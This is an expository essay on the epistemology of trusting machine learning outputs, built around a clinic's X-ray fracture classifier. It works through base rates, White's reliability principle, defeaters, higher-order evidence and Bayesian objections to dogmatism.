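# Must reliance on a model's outputs rest on prior justification of its reliability?

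## What does it mean to be justified in relying on a model's output?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long asked when people may believe sources such as their eyes, their memory, instruments and other people. More recently, they have asked the same about machine learning models. Someone who believes a model's output is relying on the model, and philosophers disagree about what makes this reliance justified. Much of the disagreement is about whether she must already have good reason to think the model reliable before its output can justify her in believing anything, or whether it is enough that the model is reliable.

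The older debates apply to models with some adjustment. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) compares a model's output with a thermometer reading, because both result from a computation that turns a complicated input into one result. It also compares the output with human testimony, because the reasoning behind both is complex and hidden. Neither comparison quite fits, since people understand how most thermometers work, and a witness can answer for what she said.

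### A clinic and its X-rays

A clinic uses a model that labels each X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture". The model correctly labels 95% of the X-rays that show a fracture and 95% of those that don't. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a fracture. The model labels 190 of them "fracture" and misses 10. Of the other 800, it labels 760 "no fracture" and wrongly labels 40 "fracture". So 190 of the 230 "fracture" labels (83%) are right, and 760 of the 770 "no fracture" labels (99%) are right.

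The drop from 95% to 83% comes from the mix of patients. Unbroken bones outnumber broken ones four to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a fair number of false alarms. A doctor therefore has less reason to believe a flag than the 95% figure suggests, and more reason to believe a clearance. Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a model is useless. A model that reported "no fracture" for every X-ray would still be right about 800 of the 1,000 patients. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients carry, where a model that hardly ever reports the disease will nearly always be right.

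A method's reliability is its tendency to give true outputs in the kind of case people use it for. Drawing on 2021 work by DeGrave and colleagues, Vandenburgh describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid in chest X-rays. The images of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The model scores very well in testing, partly because it has picked up differences between the collections, such as how much space the picture leaves above the patient's shoulders. It does less well on new patients. The hospital has measured the model's accuracy on a test set but does not yet know how reliable it is on the wards.

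### Ana, Ben and Carla

Three members of the clinic's staff look at the same flag on the same wrist, and all three come to believe that the wrist is broken. Ana has never asked herself whether the model is reliable. Ben has asked, and has no evidence either way. Carla tested the model on 300 X-rays whose right answers she had from follow-up scans, and the model labelled about 95% of them correctly. (In a real clinic Ana would have something to go on without ever asking, because hospitals seldom install machines at random. Suppose that she lacks even this. A label came up on a screen and she believed it.)

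Which of them has a justified belief depends on the standard a belief must meet to be reasonable or well-founded. Theories dispute that standard, though they share some ground. *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (Alston, 1985) treats justification as a positive evaluation of a belief relative to a single aim, having many true beliefs and few false ones. Believing the flag because the head of department likes staff who trust the new system might be prudent, but it would not make the belief justified in this sense. Justification also comes in degrees and does not guarantee truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to believe Newton's physics and were wrong. If Carla believed all 230 flags, she would be wrong about 40 patients, but most philosophers would not count those 40 beliefs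 as unjustified merely because they are false.

Believing the model's flag is different from acting on it. Vandenburgh defines trust in an algorithm as treating its output as sufficient for belief, but he notes that users may also treat the output as one factor among several, or let the algorithm decide by itself. Ben might splint the wrist without believing that it is broken, because an unnecessary splint does less harm than an unsupported fracture. A doctor may also firmly believe a clearance and still order a second scan, because 10 wrong clearances in 770 are too many when the bone is an elderly patient's hip. Vandenburgh, however, draws on philosophers who hold that people should act only on what they know, and argues that users of a trustworthy algorithm must be in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Ben's splint fits this view badly, unless he is acting on his knowledge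 that a fracture is possible and a splint harmless.

Having a justification is also different from being able to state one. Alston separates being justified from the activity of justifying, and complains that the literature constantly confuses them. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never argued for it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, likewise leaves open whether someone with a justified belief can give a justification for it, or even knows that it is justified. So if a colleague asks Ana how she knows that the wrist is broken, and Ana can only point at the screen, that doesn't settle whether her belief is justified.

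A person can also have a good justification for a belief but hold it for some other reason. Suppose Carla files her test results, forgets about them, and believes the flag because she likes the look of the display. Epistemologists would say that she has justification to believe that the wrist is broken, but that her belief is not justified, because it is based on the look of the display. In what follows, Carla believes the flag because of her test.

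### Inside and outside the believer's view

Theories of justification divide, in one major way, over which facts can count. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what the believer can be aware of (or, in another version, only on her mental life). Externalists hold that a fact beyond her awareness, such as whether the model is reliable, can settle whether she is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* points out that a theory requiring both good reasons and actual reliability is still externalist, because it lets at least one external fact matter.

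Internalists and externalists disagree about how Carla compares with a doctor at the hospital with the Covid model. Both have excellent test results and no inkling of a fault, but only Carla's model performs as well on real patients as it did in the test. An internalist will say that if everything looks the same to both of them, they are equally justified, since nothing in either one's view could have guided her to a different belief. Many externalists answer that the hospital doctor is blameless, but that this only excuses her belief and doesn't justify it, because the belief lacks the connection with the truth that justification is supposed to provide.

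In Ana's case, by contrast, the source is reliable but she has no evidence that it is. Her case closely resembles Laurence BonJour's 1980 example against externalism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour expects readers to agree that Norman's belief is not justified, and many do. Amia Srinivasan offers a case that supports the opposite verdict. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but cannot say why. She is right, and she has unconsciously picked up small cues in how he behaved. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows her host is racist and is justified in believing it. Norman and Nour both rely on a reliable process that they cannot vouch for, so anyone who accepts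 both verdicts has to find some other difference between the cases. The examples alone do not show whether Ana is justified.

### Losing a justification

Information that removes a justification is called a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with dividing defeaters into rebutting and undercutting ones. Suppose a model flags a picture of a wrist as showing a break. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the belief is false, such as a CT scan showing that the bone is whole. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the source, such as a technician mentioning that the model flags nearly every picture from the old scanner, which took this one. The wrist may well be broken, but the flag is no longer a reason to think so. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the technician had the wrong scanner in mind, the flag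 is again a reason to think the wrist is broken.

Neither type describes Ben very well. He has no CT scan and no warning from a technician, only a question he can't answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* lists a further type, due to Michael Bergmann, that fits him better. A person has a no-reason defeater when she realises that she has no reason for a belief of a kind that is reasonable to hold only with reasons. The belief that this model is reliable looks like a belief of that kind. Much of the dispute over Ben is about whether his belief about the wrist rests on it. If it does, the defeater affects his belief about the wrist too. But perhaps that belief rests on the flag alone, as Ana's does, and then it is much less clear that his unanswered question undermines it.

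### Four answers

The strictest answer is the prior-justification requirement, under which a source can justify a person's belief only if they already have justification, not drawn from that source, to think it reliable. Stewart Cohen formulated a related principle about knowledge, under which a person can gain knowledge from a source only if they know the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out that Cohen's wording doesn't specify which knowledge must come first, and that the principle needs the word "prior" to rule out learning that a source is reliable by using the source itself.

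A milder answer, such as Roger White's reliability principle, makes the demand only of people who have considered whether their method is reliable. If they lack justification for thinking it is, they are not justified in relying on it.

On a third view, relying on a model's output is justified as long as there are no defeaters. This view extends dogmatism, which is a view about experience, to models. According to dogmatism, an experience as of a cup on the table can justify the belief that there is a cup there, without independent justification for anything else, as long as there is no reason for doubt. *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) defends dogmatism about perception, and grants the sceptic that perceptual justification is always open to defeat. Applying dogmatism to a model's output is a further step, which a dogmatist about perception may decline to take.

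Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show this.

| What justified reliance requires | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior justification, always | Not justified | Not justified | Justified, if what her test rested on was itself justified |
| Prior justification, once one has raised the question | Not ruled out | Not justified | Not ruled out |
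| No defeaters | Justified | Justified, unless his open question is a defeater | Justified |
| A reliable process | Justified if the model is reliable | Justified if the model is reliable | Justified if the model is reliable |

White's principle supports only "not ruled out" in the second row, because it states a way to lose justification. It implies that Ben is not justified, but showing that Ana is justified takes some further theory. This contrast can look odd, since Ana has no more evidence than Ben, and the principle doesn't rule out her justification because she has thought about the matter less.

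The last row gives all three the same verdict, even in the bad case. If Carla's test had misled her as the Covid hospital's did, her flag-based belief would be no better than Ana's. In practice, few reliabilists require only reliability. Goldman later added that the believer must not take her own process to be unreliable, and many other externalists include a similar condition. This doesn't change the verdict on Ben, since he has not concluded that the model is unreliable.

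### Too hard or too easy

The strictest answer would require everyone to do as Carla did, but her test itself relied on follow-up scans, on the radiologists who read them, and on her own eyesight and memory when she compared the labels. If the requirement covers every source, none of these could justify anything until she had prior justification for thinking it reliable, which would have to come from yet another source. Taylor (2015), in *Is justification easy or impossible?*, adds that an endless supply of sources would not help, because each would first need justification from another, and none could be the first to justify a belief. Carla also used induction when she reasoned from 300 tested X-rays to one outside the test, and induction faces the same problem. White (2015), in *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, presents the sceptic's argument that nobody could be justified in thinking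 inductive methods reliable independently of using them, and that using them cannot supply the justification either.

Dropping the requirement also creates a problem. If Ana may believe each flag without any prior view of the model, she can spend a day recording each label and, relying on that label, what was wrong with the patient. The two agree every time, so by evening she concludes that the model is reliable, even though no one has checked any of the bones. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and almost everyone thinks that something is wrong with it. Cohen argues that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that it is reliable.

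Taylor's title refers to a dilemma. If justification requires prior justification, it seems impossible to get a first one, but if it doesn't, it seems too easy to prove almost anything reliable. According to the entry on epistemic circularity, most philosophers would accept "too easy" if those were the only options. That is understandable for eyesight or memory, which nobody can do without. A clinic can do without its model, though, and can test it against other sources, so one might impose the requirement on models and exempt the senses. The regress would then stop at the exempt sources. But anyone who makes this distinction has to explain what eyesight has that the model lacks, and reliability can't be the difference, because the clinic's model is reliable too.

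## What does White's reliability principle require?

Under Roger White's reliability principle, if someone has considered whether her method is reliable and is not justified in believing that it is, then she is not justified in believing what she concluded by using it. The principle applies to eyesight and models alike. White relies on it in *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, where he tries to work out what is troubling about induction. The principle is easy to confuse with the prior-justification requirement, but the two are worded differently.

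### The wording

The principle applies only to someone who *considers* whether her method is reliable. Ana never has, so it has no bearing on her belief that the wrist is broken. White therefore avoids a common objection, made by Enoch and Schechter in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, that requiring a belief about the reliability of one's most basic methods over-intellectualises justification. A young child can be justified in relying on perception without being able to form any belief about how reliable it is, and White's principle requires nothing of such a child. The wording leaves vague how much thought counts as considering. Ben clearly qualifies, but a doctor who once wondered for a second and has since forgotten is a harder case.

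The principle concerns the method the person actually followed. If Ben believed the wrist was broken because he could see it was bent, his ignorance about the model wouldn't count against him. The method can also be narrower than "believing the model". A doctor might be justified in thinking the model's clearances are reliable but lack that justification for its flags, which are wrong more often.

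Cariani (2015), in *Some Questions about the Problem of the Problem of Induction*, points out that White measures a method's reliability against a single history of observations. This makes sense only if White means actual reliability, which is how often the method succeeds in the course of events that really occurs. On that reading, Ben needs justification for thinking that the model does well on the X-rays it is given in this clinic, but not for thinking that it would do well in every imaginable hospital. The principle also sets no minimum success rate, so it doesn't settle whether a method that is right 83% of the time counts as reliable.

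Being justified in believing that a method is reliable requires much less than proof. Carla's 300 X-rays don't prove that the model will get the next one right, but they can justify her in thinking that it probably will. The belief can be justified even if it is false. On an internalist view, the doctor at the Covid hospital is justified in thinking her model reliable although it isn't, so the principle doesn't count against her.

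The justification doesn't have to consist of evidence either. Some philosophers believe in default justification, which a person has without doing anything to earn it, and the principle's wording doesn't exclude a default justification for thinking one's method reliable. Cariani suggests exploring whether people have default justification for conclusions they reach by treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another, even if White's argument rules it out for conclusions reached by induction.

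White's principle does not contain the word "prior" either. Suppose that Ben believes the flag at nine, starts to wonder about the model at ten, and hears about Carla's test at eleven. Between ten and eleven his belief is not justified. From eleven onwards the principle no longer rules out that it is justified, even though Ben gained his justification for thinking the model reliable two hours after he formed the belief. The prior-justification requirement would already have applied at nine, before Ben wondered about the model, and would have required a justification that he did not draw from the model. White's wording does not restrict the source of the justification, so a separate argument would be needed to show that the model's own outputs cannot justify anyone in thinking it reliable.

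### What the principle adds to scepticism

White thinks that some ways of stating the worry about induction are "underwhelming", because they depend on assumptions that don't survive much scrutiny. An example would be the complaint that ten thousand sunrises do not guarantee another one, which should trouble only people who think that a justified belief requires a guarantee, and hardly anyone thinks that.

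Of the arguments for scepticism, White finds the dilemma over justifying induction perhaps the most disturbing. Taken alone, it concerns a single belief, the belief that induction is reliable. Someone could concede that she will never be justified in holding that belief and still claim to be justified in expecting the sun to rise. The reliability principle closes off this reply, and the sceptic's argument then runs as follows:

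1. If someone considers whether induction is reliable, and is not justified in believing that it is, then none of her inductive conclusions is justified.
2. She cannot be justified in believing that induction is reliable, whether or not she uses induction to show it.
3. So once she has considered the question, none of her inductive conclusions is justified.

The principle applies to everyone who has followed the argument this far, since they have all considered the question. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, therefore presents it as the assumption that makes the problem of induction important. He finds White's arguments for the principle convincing and assumes it from then on.

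White keeps the principle but avoids scepticism by rejecting the second step. He offers an argument for the reliability of induction that does not depend on experience, though Schurz argues that it fails, as do Barnett and Li in *Fool Me Once*. The principle leads to scepticism only where no justification for a method's reliability is available. For an X-ray model, such justification seems to be available, as long as one grants Carla induction and the other things her test relied on.

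### Reasons to accept it

Suppose Ben tells a colleague, "The wrist is broken, but I have no reason to think that the way I found out is any good." He hasn't contradicted himself, since the wrist may be broken however he formed his belief. Still, he seems to take back his claim as he makes it. If his belief were justified, it is hard to see why he would sound so incoherent when honestly describing his situation.

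Ben's remark may sound odd because people who assert something usually imply that they have good grounds for it, and he goes on to admit that he has none. That wouldn't show that his belief is unjustified. But holding the belief while admitting that he has no good grounds for it is uncomfortable even if he keeps it to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a more severe version, epistemic akrasia, in which a person holds a belief that she judges is probably irrational or unsupported by her evidence. Ben doesn't go that far, because he has formed no view about whether his belief is any good.

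Philosophers disagree about how bad this milder condition is. Hazlett (2012), in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, argues that it can sometimes be reasonable to believe something while suspending judgement about whether the belief is reasonable, and makes this part of an account of humility. Alexander, in *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt*, argues that if someone justifiably suspends judgement about which attitude to a claim is justified, they are not justified in having any attitude to it. Alexander's view is stronger than White needs, and it would be awkward in a clinic, because Ben would not even be justified in suspending judgement about the wrist. Both philosophers discuss doubts about whether a belief is reasonable or justified. Ben doubts the model's reliability, which gives him that kind of doubt about his belief only if he thinks the belief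 can't be reasonable unless the model is reliable.

Denying the principle also makes it harder to explain why some beliefs are unjustified. Schurz describes a simple inductive rule, which predicts whichever of two events has happened more often so far, and a counter-inductive rule, which always predicts the opposite. Someone who follows the counter-inductive rule expects no sunrise tomorrow because there have been so many. Suppose she asks whether her rule is reliable, finds no justification for thinking it is, and keeps using it. Her belief about tomorrow looks plainly unjustified, and the principle explains why.

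Anyone who rejects the principle needs another explanation of why the counter-inductivist is not justified. Reminding her that her rule has failed every morning of her life won't help, because by her own rule, past failure is a reason to expect success tomorrow. They also can't claim that the rule would fail in every possible world. Schurz shows that if two events strictly alternate, starting with the one the counter-inductive rule predicts first, that rule gets every prediction right and the inductive rule gets every one wrong. An externalist can answer that sunrises don't alternate, so her rule is unreliable. But that answer doesn't apply to BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, who is reliable. If Norman asks himself whether he has such a power, finds no evidence of it and still believes that the President is in New York, the principle implies that he is not justified. Someone who rejects the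 principle has to accept that his belief is justified or find some other fault with it.

This argument is not decisive, because there are other ways to find fault with bad methods. Enoch and Schechter agree that something must separate perception from wishful thinking. They argue that perception, unlike wishful thinking, is indispensable to projects that a rational person cannot give up, such as making sense of the world. But this defence covers only basic methods, which support a person's other methods without resting on any themselves. Enoch and Schechter write that someone may be justified in relying on her thermometer because she already has justification for believing that it is reliable, and they think it irresponsible to use any non-basic method without possessing a justification for it. An X-ray model is surely a non-basic method. Their account therefore explains why one might exempt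 eyesight, but not the model, from the need for prior justification, even if both are reliable. It is also stricter about models than White's principle, because it applies to Ana as well as to Ben.

### Can a question destroy a justification?

If Ana is justified and Ben is not, he lost his justification merely by thinking more carefully than she did. A clinic could then keep its doctors' beliefs justified by discouraging them from asking questions, which can't be right.

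One response is to deny that Ana was ever justified, which the principle allows. On this view, Ben's question only revealed that neither he nor Ana was justified to begin with. But then the restriction to people who have considered the question makes no difference to who is justified, and a stronger principle that applies to everyone must also be true.

The alternative is to treat Ben's loss as ordinary defeat. People often lose a justification when they learn something new, and nobody thinks this a reason to avoid information. A doctor who hears about the model's trouble with the old scanner may lose her justification for believing a flag, but she is better informed than before. Ben has heard nothing like this. His lack of new information doesn't settle the matter, though, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts suspended judgements, along with beliefs and experiences, among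 the mental states that can act as defeaters. Bergmann (2005), in *Defeaters and Higher-Level Requirements*, rejects the general requirement that a justified belief must come with a further belief about its credentials, and tries to explain why the requirement appeals to people. Someone who shares his view could still accept that Ben has a defeater while denying that Ana needs any view about the model.

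Philosophers discuss a similar loss under the name of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of one's own thinking. In the standard example, which Schoenfield (2015) discusses in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, a pilot calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen at her altitude can impair reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations at that height get the right answer only half the time. Many philosophers think that even if her calculation was correct, she should lower her confidence that she has enough fuel to about 50%.

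Schoenfield imagines a "cocky pilot" who disagrees. He argues that his calculation shows he has enough fuel, and that is what he concluded, so this must be one of the times he is right. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, objects that such reasoning begs the question, because it answers a doubt about a piece of reasoning by relying on that same reasoning. Ben would make the same mistake if he argued that the model must be working because the wrist is broken and the model flagged it.

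Ben doubts an instrument, while the pilot doubts herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction, taken from Richard Feldman. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall can still think that she responded sensibly to what she saw, but the pilot has to wonder whether her evidence ever supported her conclusion. A radiologist reading X-rays at the end of a night shift may be in the pilot's position, while Ben is closer to the person looking at the wall. White's principle covers both kinds of doubt because believing an instrument and doing a calculation are both methods.

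Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, deny that the pilot should lose confidence about the fuel. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the warning should change the pilot's view of her own reasoning but not her belief about the fuel. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, answers Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments and defends the more common view that the pilot should lose confidence. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, the pilot would believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that if this were rational, a pilot who received such warnings repeatedly could count each of her conclusions as correct, infer that she had an excellent track record, and decide that she had never been impaired. This objection is a strong reason to accept that the warning defeats the pilot's belief.

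Even so, the pilot has evidence that she is unreliable, whereas Ben has only a question. Vavova and Christensen, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, distinguish two possible requirements. The first is that people revise their beliefs to the extent that they lack good independent reason to trust them. The second is that people revise their beliefs only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think themselves mistaken. Vavova and Christensen argue that the first leads to scepticism and the second avoids it. White's principle looks more like the first. If a mere question can defeat a belief, people could lose their justification for trusting their memory just by wondering about it. Schoenfield (2022) argues that deliberation aimed at truth cannot settle when to defer to a doubt, and so cannot explain why people should give up beliefs in cases like the pilot's without becoming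 sceptics about everything.

Christensen avoids scepticism by suggesting that people have a default entitlement to trust their own thinking. Part of his argument is close to White's principle. It seems impossible to base beliefs rationally on a source whose reliability one cannot rationally trust, so to have any rational beliefs, people must be able to trust themselves without first collecting evidence. On this view, someone who asks whether her memory is reliable and finds no evidence either way is still justified in thinking that it is. She therefore meets White's condition, and asking the question does not remove her justification for relying on her memory.

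This makes the "mere question" reply convincing for memory, but it doesn't help Ben. The entitlement Christensen describes covers a person's own thinking, and Ben would need one that covers a machine somebody else installed. Christensen also notes that ordinary people have plenty of evidence about their own thinking, such as whether they feel clear-headed and how well they have done on similar problems. He argues that there is no sharp line between having evidence of impairment and having none by imagining a drug that wrecks the reasoning of everyone who takes it, then one that affects 30% of them, then 1%, then 0.01%. At 0.01%, the person should treat her case much as if she had never heard of a drug. She can go back to trusting her reasoning because she had good reason to trust it before, whereas Ben never had such a reason to trust the model.

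We can also ask how often Ben should expect the model to be right. Calibrationism, as Schoenfield calls it, is the view that a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she can reasonably expect of herself, so the pilot should be 60% confident if she is 60% reliable. Schoenfield argues that the main versions of this view fail, one of them because it would make matching confidence to expected reliability the only condition on rational belief in far too many cases. But Ben's case needs only the weaker claim that confidence should not greatly exceed the reliability one has reason to expect. Neither Ben nor Ana has any basis for estimating the model's reliability, so neither has reason to expect it to be high. Unless the model's actual reliability is enough for justification, as externalists may say it is, the more plausible conclusion is that neither of them was justified,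 and that Ben's question only made this apparent.

### Deployers have already considered the question

The clinic's director is a deployer because she chose the model and answers for its use. If she evaluates the model, she cannot be in Ana's position, because evaluating it means considering whether it is reliable. The restriction that makes White's principle mild for most people therefore does not exempt her, and the principle already applies to her when she orders Carla's test. If the test turns out to be too small to support any conclusion, she is in Ben's position and is not justified in forming beliefs from the model's labels alone.

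She can't easily avoid the principle by refusing to evaluate the model either, because if she decides that a test would cost too much, she has presumably considered whether the clinic needs one. The principle wouldn't apply to a director who bought the model without thinking about its accuracy, just as it doesn't apply to Ana. But that director would hardly be in a better position to believe the model's labels, and Enoch and Schechter would call her irresponsible.

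The director also needs justification for the method the clinic actually follows. If the clinic believes flags on X-rays from both scanners, a test that used only X-rays from the new scanner may not be enough. But the clinic can switch the model on before she finishes testing it. For the first few months, the doctors could read every X-ray themselves and compare their readings with the model's labels, as long as nobody relies on a flag alone to conclude that a bone is broken. White's principle permits this, and so does the prior-justification requirement, since the doctors' readings are evidence from a source other than the model. If the director instead skipped the readings and used the labels as her evidence that the model works, the prior-justification requirement would always rule this out, whereas White's principle would rule it out only if the labels could not justify her in thinking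 the model reliable.

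## Does probability theory show that trust in the source must come first?

Dogmatists hold that someone who seems to see a cup can be justified in believing there is one, without first being justified in trusting her eyes. Roger White and others argue that this conflicts with the rules of probability. If they are right, the case for prior justification rests on mathematics that nearly everyone accepts rather than on intuitions about Ana or Norman.

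### What dogmatists claim

Pryor's dogmatism covers only what an experience represents as being so. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* illustrates this limit with a laptop whose battery indicator reads 0%. You can see that the indicator reads 0%, but you can't see that the battery is flat. Your justification for believing it is flat is mediate, because it rests partly on your justification for believing other things, such as what the indicator is for. By contrast, dogmatists think that seeing a hand can give you immediate justification for believing it is a hand, which is justification that doesn't rest on justification for any other belief.

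Dogmatism is appealing partly because it fits how people talk. If someone asks why you believe there is an apple on the table, "because I see it" is a normal answer, and it would be odd to add that you have reasons to think your faculties are reliable. Dogmatism also offers a reply to the sceptic. If you are justified in believing that this is a hand, you can infer that it isn't a plastic replica. Your experience would then justify you in rejecting a hypothesis on which the experience is misleading.

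### White's argument

White (2006) argues in *Problems for Dogmatism* that seeming to see a hand justifies a person in believing that there is a hand only if they have independent justification for denying the sceptical alternatives. These are hypotheses on which there is no hand but it would still look as if there were one. Independent justification is justification the person would have without the experience.

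His main argument is Bayesian. Bayesians represent beliefs as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, called credences, and hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. When she learns something, she adopts the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true. In the clinic, let p be "there is a fracture" and e be "the model labels the X-ray 'fracture'". Let sh be the sceptical alternative, a false alarm in which the model labels the X-ray "fracture" but there is no fracture. Pr(p|e) is the probability of a fracture given that label.

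1. If there is a fracture, there is no false alarm. So p can't be more probable than not-sh, whatever else one supposes, and Pr(p|e) ≤ Pr(not-sh|e).
2. Every false alarm involves a flag, so Pr(e|sh) = 1. By Bayes' theorem, Pr(sh|e) = Pr(sh) × Pr(e|sh) / Pr(e) = Pr(sh) / Pr(e). Since Pr(e) is at most 1, dividing by it can't make the result smaller than Pr(sh). So Pr(not-sh|e) ≤ Pr(not-sh).
3. Therefore Pr(p|e) ≤ Pr(not-sh|e) ≤ Pr(not-sh).

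The clinic expects 40 false alarms among 1,000 patients, so Pr(not-sh) is 0.96 before the model gives its label. After a flag, only the 230 flagged patients are relevant, and 40 of them have no fracture, so Pr(not-sh) falls to 0.83. The flag is good evidence of a fracture, because it raises the probability of one from 0.20 to 0.83. But it also makes a false alarm more likely, so it cannot be what justifies the doctor in ruling one out.

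White makes the same point with a card game, which the lecture notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) work through. While Jack sleeps, someone draws one of three cards and, depending on the card, replaces his hands with fakes, leaves them alone, or cuts them off and leaves stumps. When Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, his credence that he doesn't have fake hands should be 2/3. He then lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. That rules out the stumps and leaves two equally likely cards, so his credence should drop to 1/2. A dogmatist has to explain why ordinary experience works differently.

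White also argues from what people can foresee. A super-fake-hand looks exactly like a hand and prevents anyone from getting evidence that it is not one. Suppose a man is about to raise his arm, and you are not yet justified in believing that he has no super-fake-hand. If no hand appears, you will be justified in believing this, because a super-fake-hand would look like a hand. If a hand appears but you have some reason to suspect a trick, you will also be justified, because a super-fake-hand would have prevented you from having such a reason. If a hand appears and nothing looks suspicious, dogmatism implies that you are justified in believing it is a real hand, and so not a super-fake-hand. You can therefore tell in advance that you will be justified whatever happens. White holds that if you are justified in believing that you will be justified in believing something, you are already justified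 in believing it. So you must have been justified before the man moved, which contradicts the starting assumption.

White's remaining objection is that dogmatism permits bootstrapping.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality limits how confident anyone can become in a fracture by learning of a flag. If Ben's credence in not-sh was 0.6 beforehand, the flag can't rationally raise his credence in a fracture above 0.6. But a high credence in not-sh doesn't require trust in the model. Someone could be almost certain that the next X-ray won't produce a false alarm simply because she has heard that the model rarely flags anything. Of the 960 patients in 1,000 who don't get a false alarm, 770 don't get a flag. A model that flagged 1% of X-rays at random would produce only 8 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so Pr(not-sh) would be 0.992, even higher than for the clinic's model. Its flags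 would still be worthless, because only 20% of the flagged patients would have a fracture, the same as in the clinic as a whole.

The inequality also doesn't settle what the doctor's justification rests on. Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, accepts White's mathematics and agrees that people's justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses doesn't come from experience. He may even grant that everyone who has perceptual justification also has independent justification for rejecting those hypotheses. But he denies that the perceptual justification must rest on the independent one. For example, whenever seeing a hand justifies him in believing that it is a hand, he also has justification for believing that all hands are hands, but that trivial truth plays no part in making his experience a reason to believe that he is seeing a hand.

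He also explains why the two justifications might always occur together. Suppose that people are justified by default in rejecting a sceptical hypothesis unless they have reason to suspect it is true. Everyone agrees that such a reason would undermine perceptual justification. The lack of one could therefore account for both justifications, without either being the basis of the other. Dogmatists can also use this to answer the argument about super-fake-hands. They can accept that people were justified all along in believing there was no super-fake-hand, but deny that the justification people get from seeing the hand depends on this.

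Moretti doesn't find this convincing. White's inequality requires the prior credence in not-sh to be at least as high as the later credence in the hand. Moretti thinks the most natural explanation is that the justification for believing in the hand rests on prior justification for believing not-sh, and that Silins's default justification doesn't explain the inequality. But the inequality needs no such explanation, because it follows from how sh is defined. It holds for any two claims, including "it will rain tomorrow" and "Ana is wearing a blue coat". Since it holds even where neither claim is evidence for the other, it can't be a sign that one justification rests on another.

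Given Silins's distinction, someone could accept the prior-justification requirement and still agree with him that the belief doesn't rest on the prior justification. To rule out his position, the requirement would have to cover what justifies the belief as well as what justification the believer must have.

### Other replies to White

Some philosophers reject an earlier step. Moretti objects that White treats the evidence as the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand", while dogmatists think the evidence is the experience itself. He accepts that the belief should reduce one's confidence that the hand isn't fake, because that belief would also be true if the hand were fake. But the experience represents that this is a hand, which would be false if the hand were fake. He therefore sees no reason to accept White's claim that the experience should also reduce that confidence.

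Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, thinks this reply would make dogmatism incompatible with Bayesianism after all, because Bayesians can update only on propositions and an experience isn't one. His own reply is that White updates on the wrong proposition. Any series of Bayesian updates must start with a change in credence that the theory doesn't explain, since having an experience isn't a change in credence. The laws of probability don't determine which credence should change first. White assumes that only the credence in "it looks to me as if this is a hand" changes directly. A dogmatist thinks the experience immediately justifies "this is a hand" too, so she should raise her credence in that directly.

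Suppose a doctor sees a broken bone sticking through the skin. Before she looked, her credence that the bone would look broken without being broken was 0.04. White's inequality would cap her credence in a break at 0.96. Miller would let what she sees raise it directly to 0.99, which leaves at most 0.01 for a misleading appearance. Her credence can still rise to 0.99 if she also updates on the fact that the bone looks broken to her, because the cap applies only when she updates on that fact alone.

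On the standard rule, she could update on "the bone is broken" only by becoming certain of it, and then later evidence of a trick could hardly change her mind. Miller therefore recommends Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, under which she can update on p without becoming certain. Her new credence in any other claim A is a weighted average:

Pr_new(A) = Pr_old(A|p) × Pr_new(p) + Pr_old(A|not-p) × Pr_new(not-p)

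White assumes that evidence that gives someone justification for a claim should also raise her credence in it. Kung rejects this assumption in a 2010 paper, arguing that evidence can support a claim without raising credence in it. An experience could therefore give someone a reason to believe that her hand isn't fake while her credence in this falls. Other defenders of dogmatism, including Weatherson and Pryor, change the mathematics so that the credence doesn't have to fall.

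### From experience to instruments

Moretti's and Miller's replies don't help someone reading the model's output. A doctor who looks at the screen sees the word "fracture", but she doesn't see a fracture, just as Moretti doesn't see a flat battery. Even on a dogmatist's view, what she sees immediately justifies only the belief that the model has flagged the X-ray, which is e. If Miller is right, White was wrong to treat e as all the evidence in perception, but e is all the doctor learns from the screen. The case might be different for a radiologist who looks at the X-ray and seems to see the break, depending on whether a trained person can literally see a fracture.

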